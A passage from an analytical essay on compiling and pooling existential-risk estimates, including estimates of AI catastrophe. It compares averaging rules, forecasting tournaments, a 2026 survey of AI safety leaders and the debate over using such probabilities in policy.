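Aird argued that publishing numbers was still probably better than publishing nothing, or using words like "plausible", and perhaps much better. The AI estimates support him. Fodor and Shlegeris could both call a catastrophe "possible", which would hide the thousandfold difference between their figures. The tenfold error in Garfinkel's entry is small by comparison. But a wrong figure is harder to notice than a vague word, because readers have no reason to suspect that 5.5% is wrong.

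Giving a number may also make people think harder about what they are predicting. In the exchange about Tipler's remark, Aird doubted that someone who gave no number had spent more than a few seconds thinking about exactly what they were predicting or how likely it was. He wasn't very sure that people who gave numbers had thought about it for longer. David Kristoffersson, his colleague at Convergence Analysis, expected that working out an estimate would deepen a person's understanding, particularly if they broke it down by cause. He also saw a danger that many poor estimates could swamp a few good ones. Metaforecast makes this more likely by giving all the estimates the same two stars.

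An estimate can also depend heavily on how the question is asked, and Aird's database rarely records the question. In a discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a commenter pointed to a finding that members of the public gave risk estimates about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Another commenter suspected that examples of very unlikely events had caused more of the difference than the odds format.

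An estimate can also include uncertainty in the figures themselves. In his comments, Aird quoted a passage from Beard and colleagues about evidential reasoning, a method in which people estimate how much each piece of evidence supports each outcome. For example, the fact that humans adapt well to environmental change might give 30% support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to it not surviving. The remaining 60% is assigned to neither outcome. A formula then combines the figures for all the evidence. Metaforecast's yes-or-no format can't record an unassigned share, because its two probabilities must add up to 100%.

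Aird's own safeguards were simpler, and the import kept some of them. It copied his notes and most links to the original sources, and the notes make the errors easy to find. A search engine has no equivalent of the blank spreadsheet, so users see someone else's number first.

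## Combining the estimates into one figure

The database lists estimates but does not average them. Anyone who wants a single figure for total risk, or for risk from AI, first has to make the estimates cover the same length of time and then choose a rule for combining different people's probabilities.

### Matching the periods

Someone has tried this for total risk, in an unattributed copy of the version that Aird last updated on 20 May 2020. The copy has extra columns that convert each estimate to a yearly and a per-century figure. If the probability of catastrophe over T years is p, and every year is equally dangerous, then:

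risk per century = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/T)

For Leslie's estimate of 30% or more over five centuries, this gives:

1 − 0.7^(100/500) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9%

The copy converts eight of the twelve rows on total risk. Most of the others have no clear period.

| Estimate | As given | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | 1% over 80 years | 1.2% |
| Metaculus median, 2019 | 1% over 80 years | 1.2% |
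| Leslie, 1996 | At or above 30% over 500 years | 6.9% |
| Ord, 2020 | About 17% over 100 years | 17% |
| Simpson, a 2016 paper | 0.2% a year | 18.1% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% over 92 years | 20.5% |
| Wells, a 2009 book | 0.3–0.4% a year | 29.6% |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50% over 97 years | 51.1% |

The copy gives the mean of the last column as 18.2% and the median as 17.6%. The geometric mean of odds, a pooling rule explained below, is about 11%.

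These results depend on small decisions about the inputs. The copy treats Leslie's and Rees's limits as exact figures. It uses the Metaculus median of 1%, although Aird also recorded a mean of 8%, and switching to the mean would raise the 11% to 14%. Another column gives each estimate a quality weight: 10 for the 2008 conference, 3 for Metaculus and 1 for everyone else. The printed averages don't use these weights. Applying them would give more than half the total weight to the 2008 conference survey, even though Aird built the database so that people would rely on that survey less. The mean would change only slightly, to 17.5%, but only because the conference's figure is already close to the average.

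The assumption that every year is equally dangerous is a bigger problem. If most of the danger Leslie had in mind falls in the first of the five centuries, the risk for that century is closer to 30% than to 7%. The same assumption can inflate a figure when someone extends it over a longer period. Luisa Rodriguez's report for Rethink Priorities (2019) estimated the chance of a nuclear war at 1.17% a year, later corrected to 1.1%. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) converted the 1.17% into a chance of nearly 60% over a 75-year life. Rodriguez had used the same assumption to get yearly figures, and admitted in a footnote that it isn't true.

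*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* explains why compounding a yearly estimate can overstate the risk over a century. Someone who gives a 1% chance of war this year is usually unsure of the true yearly rate, and each peaceful year is some evidence that the rate is low. Suppose there is an even chance that the rate is 2% and an even chance that it is zero. The risk this year is 1%, which the formula turns into 63% over a century. But the risk over a century can't be above 50%, because there is an even chance that the rate is zero. The right answer is half of what a 2% rate would produce, or about 43%. With inputs that the post's author considered more realistic, allowing for this learning lowered the estimated risk of nuclear war over a century from 76% to 57%.

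The formula fails in another way for AI. A commenter on the same post called AI a "step risk rather than a state risk". The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do, whereas much of the danger from AI may come with one transition, when people first build systems more capable than themselves. Applied to Ord's 10% by 2120, the formula gives about 1% for the first ten years and 19% for two centuries. The 1% would be far too low if the transition came within those ten years, and the 19% would be too high if people had survived the transition by 2120 and were still in charge. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk, so converting his total has the same problem.

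### Three rules and six AI estimates

The simplest pooling rules are the mean and the median. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more calculation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The rule multiplies n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

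Six of the nine AI entries from May 2020 are single percentages that at least look like probabilities of a catastrophe. Ord gave 10%, Shlegeris 50% and Fodor 0.05%, while Shah, the 2008 conference and the 2017 survey of AI researchers all gave 5%. Their pooled odds are:

(0.111 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 × 1 × 0.0005)^(1/6) ≈ 0.0448

Dividing 0.0448 by 1.0448 gives a probability of 4.3%. The table compares this with the results of the other two rules and shows the effect of leaving out the lowest or the highest estimate.

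| Estimates included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 12.5% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Without Fodor | 15% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Without Shlegeris | 5% | 5% | 2.4% |

Since the six entries measure different things, none of these results is the probability of any particular event, but they do show how the rules behave. Shlegeris's estimate accounts for two-thirds of the mean. Fodor's tentative estimate hardly affects the mean but more than halves the geometric mean of odds. If he had written 0.0005% instead, the geometric mean would fall to 2% and the mean would still be 12.5%. The median looks steady, mainly because half the entries are 5%.

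### Which rule to use

The best evidence for the geometric mean of odds comes from questions whose answers are now known. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts, using 69 questions about world politics and about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both the mean and the median. A version that moved the combined forecast further from 50% was even more accurate.

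A later comparison tested each rule on about 850 Metaculus questions. The score was the average squared difference between the rule's probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower was better. With every forecaster weighted equally, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122 respectively, a bigger difference than the choice of rule made.

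It is unclear how much of this applies to existential risk. The Metaculus questions typically had dozens of forecasters each, all predicting the same event, while Aird has only six AI entries, which don't all predict the same event. There is also no track record for weighting the estimates.

A theoretical argument also supports the rule. Suppose everyone agrees that a new piece of evidence should double the odds of a catastrophe. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled odds double whether people update before or after pooling. If they average the probabilities instead, the result can depend on the order.

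*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean, partly because the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up. For example, if exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others, pooling the odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The mean gives each event a third. This matters for a database organised by cause, where a reader may want the pooled risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war to be consistent with the pooled total. One commenter suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The post's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

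Another argument for the mean concerns decisions, such as choosing between saving ten lives for certain and taking a gamble that would save 500 if it worked. Suppose one expert gives the gamble a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, so the gamble would save about 25 lives on average and is the better choice. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, or five lives, which would make the certain option better. If one of the experts is right and there is no way to tell which, the mean is correct, and the gamble is worth taking however low the lower estimate is.

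The mean can also give absurd results, as a commenter on the same post showed. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, which would make the tickets seem well worth buying.

Some supporters of the geometric mean now make an exception for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. They would combine these with the arithmetic mean, since at most one can be right, and keep the geometric mean for estimates from people who have each weighed all the arguments they know. Aird's AI entries mix all-things-considered views, such as Ord's, with estimates like Shah's, which he gave before taking other people's opinions into account.

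The choice of average matters in Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay gives about 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Bates reached this figure by taking the geometric mean of many synthetic forecasts, which differed in their assumptions about the future. The arithmetic mean and the median were both higher. A critic on the essay's forum page objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across different possible worlds. The objection seems right, because if there is an even chance of living in a dangerous world or a safe one, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the risks in the two worlds.

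No rule that uses only the final figures can be right every time. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts both start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim, and end at 25%. Someone who combined their evidence would arrive at 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. All three rules give 25% in both cases. Estimators who have read one another share much of their evidence, so the correction to a rule's result should be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

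### Aird's nuclear database

Aird tried out his improvements in the Database of Nuclear Risk Estimates, which grew out of a project Rodriguez started. According to Rethink Priorities' *Risks from Nuclear Weapons*, she led the organisation's early work on the subject before Aird took over.

Rodriguez's 1.1% a year is a simple average of four figures: 1.4% from history, 2.21% from a 2005 expert survey, 0.4% from superforecasters and 0.39% from the 2008 Oxford conference. The geometric mean of odds would be about 0.84%. She thought a formal method that updated on each piece of evidence would have been better, but didn't have time for it.

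*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides very probably by Aird, sets out a more careful approach. The common faults it lists in this kind of work include giving weaker sources the same weight as stronger ones and relying only on the mean of the probabilities. It proposes extrapolating from existing estimates until there are many for each of a few key quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict, and showing readers the assumptions behind each extrapolation. It also suggests weighting the estimates and showing several kinds of average alongside measures of how far the estimates differ. The author was unsure whether the extrapolation was sensible, and wondered about multiplying whole distributions instead of single figures.

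The slides include objections to the project. The inputs may be noisy or biased, and collecting them gives one type of evidence a lot of prominence. Pooling can overstate agreement when estimates aren't independent, and disagreement when some are poor. Critics might accuse the compiler of repeating alarmist guesses from "random bloggers and cranks", or of implying that nuclear war is unlikely. The work is also slow, and people who disagree about what to do often disagree about something other than the level of risk.

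In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a table comparing estimates of extinction or existential risk from nuclear weapons over roughly the next century. Aird's 2021 figure, from the nuclear work, is the highest at 1.58%. The 2008 conference's is 1%, Ord's is 0.1%, and two groups in the institute's own tournament gave 0.55% (nuclear experts) and 0.074% (superforecasters). The institute warned that the outcomes differ slightly. It labelled Aird's figure an "extrapolated median estimate", meaning that it summarises other people's estimates after conversion. Ord's and the conference's estimates were both in Aird's earlier database and probably went into his figure, so averaging the table would probably count them twice.

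### Whose estimates go in

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in various fields. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The groups still disagreed at the end, when the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

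The nuclear forecasts suggest where some disagreements of this kind come from. The experts' median forecast was an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 4%. The groups' forecasts for extinction, defined in the question as fewer than 5,000 people left, differed more than sevenfold. The institute thought the groups might disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war.

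By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Language models scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This is a reason not to give superforecasters extra weight on AI. It is weaker evidence that their extinction estimates are too low, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

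Choosing people for their disagreement widens the gap further. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The mean of those two figures is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but a reader who saw only one of these averages couldn't tell that there were two camps.

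At the other end, a February 2026 survey polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Respondents | Date | What they estimated | Median |
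|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome of advanced AI | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different outcomes. One 2026 respondent put extinction alone below 10%, and another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

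Critics of the 2026 survey focused on its sample. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by influential members of the same circle, and then reported the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another thought such surveys should distinguish groups such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. A third pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

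An organiser agreed that the sample was selected, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much. Many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them, and the answers covered a wide range. That is a fair reply about the memos, but 25% is still not an estimate of what informed people in general believe. The published results included a warning that the respondents had selected themselves.

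### Whether governments should use such figures

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using any of these numbers in policy. They accepted that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on, but pointed out that governments have to set priorities and spend little time on risks such as alien invasion. They objected to forecasts of rare or unique events in the distant future, except in purely physical systems, such as an asteroid's path, which astronomers can calculate. Estimates of AI risk have no comparable model behind them and no past cases to draw on, so they thought that putting a number on the risk made speculation look like measurement.

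On this view the choice between 4.3% and 12.5% hardly matters, because pooling can't add evidence that the individual estimates lack. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

Molly Hickman replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. She had worked on the tournament's data and by then worked for Metaculus, an interest she disclosed. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that policies restricting AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

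The objection is good, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to judge the danger somehow, even if it never writes down a percentage. Estimates of 0.38% and 25% may lead to the same decision if the measure imposes only a minor burden, but they may not if it imposes a heavy one. The difference between the two estimates depends much more on whom the government asks than on how it averages the answers.
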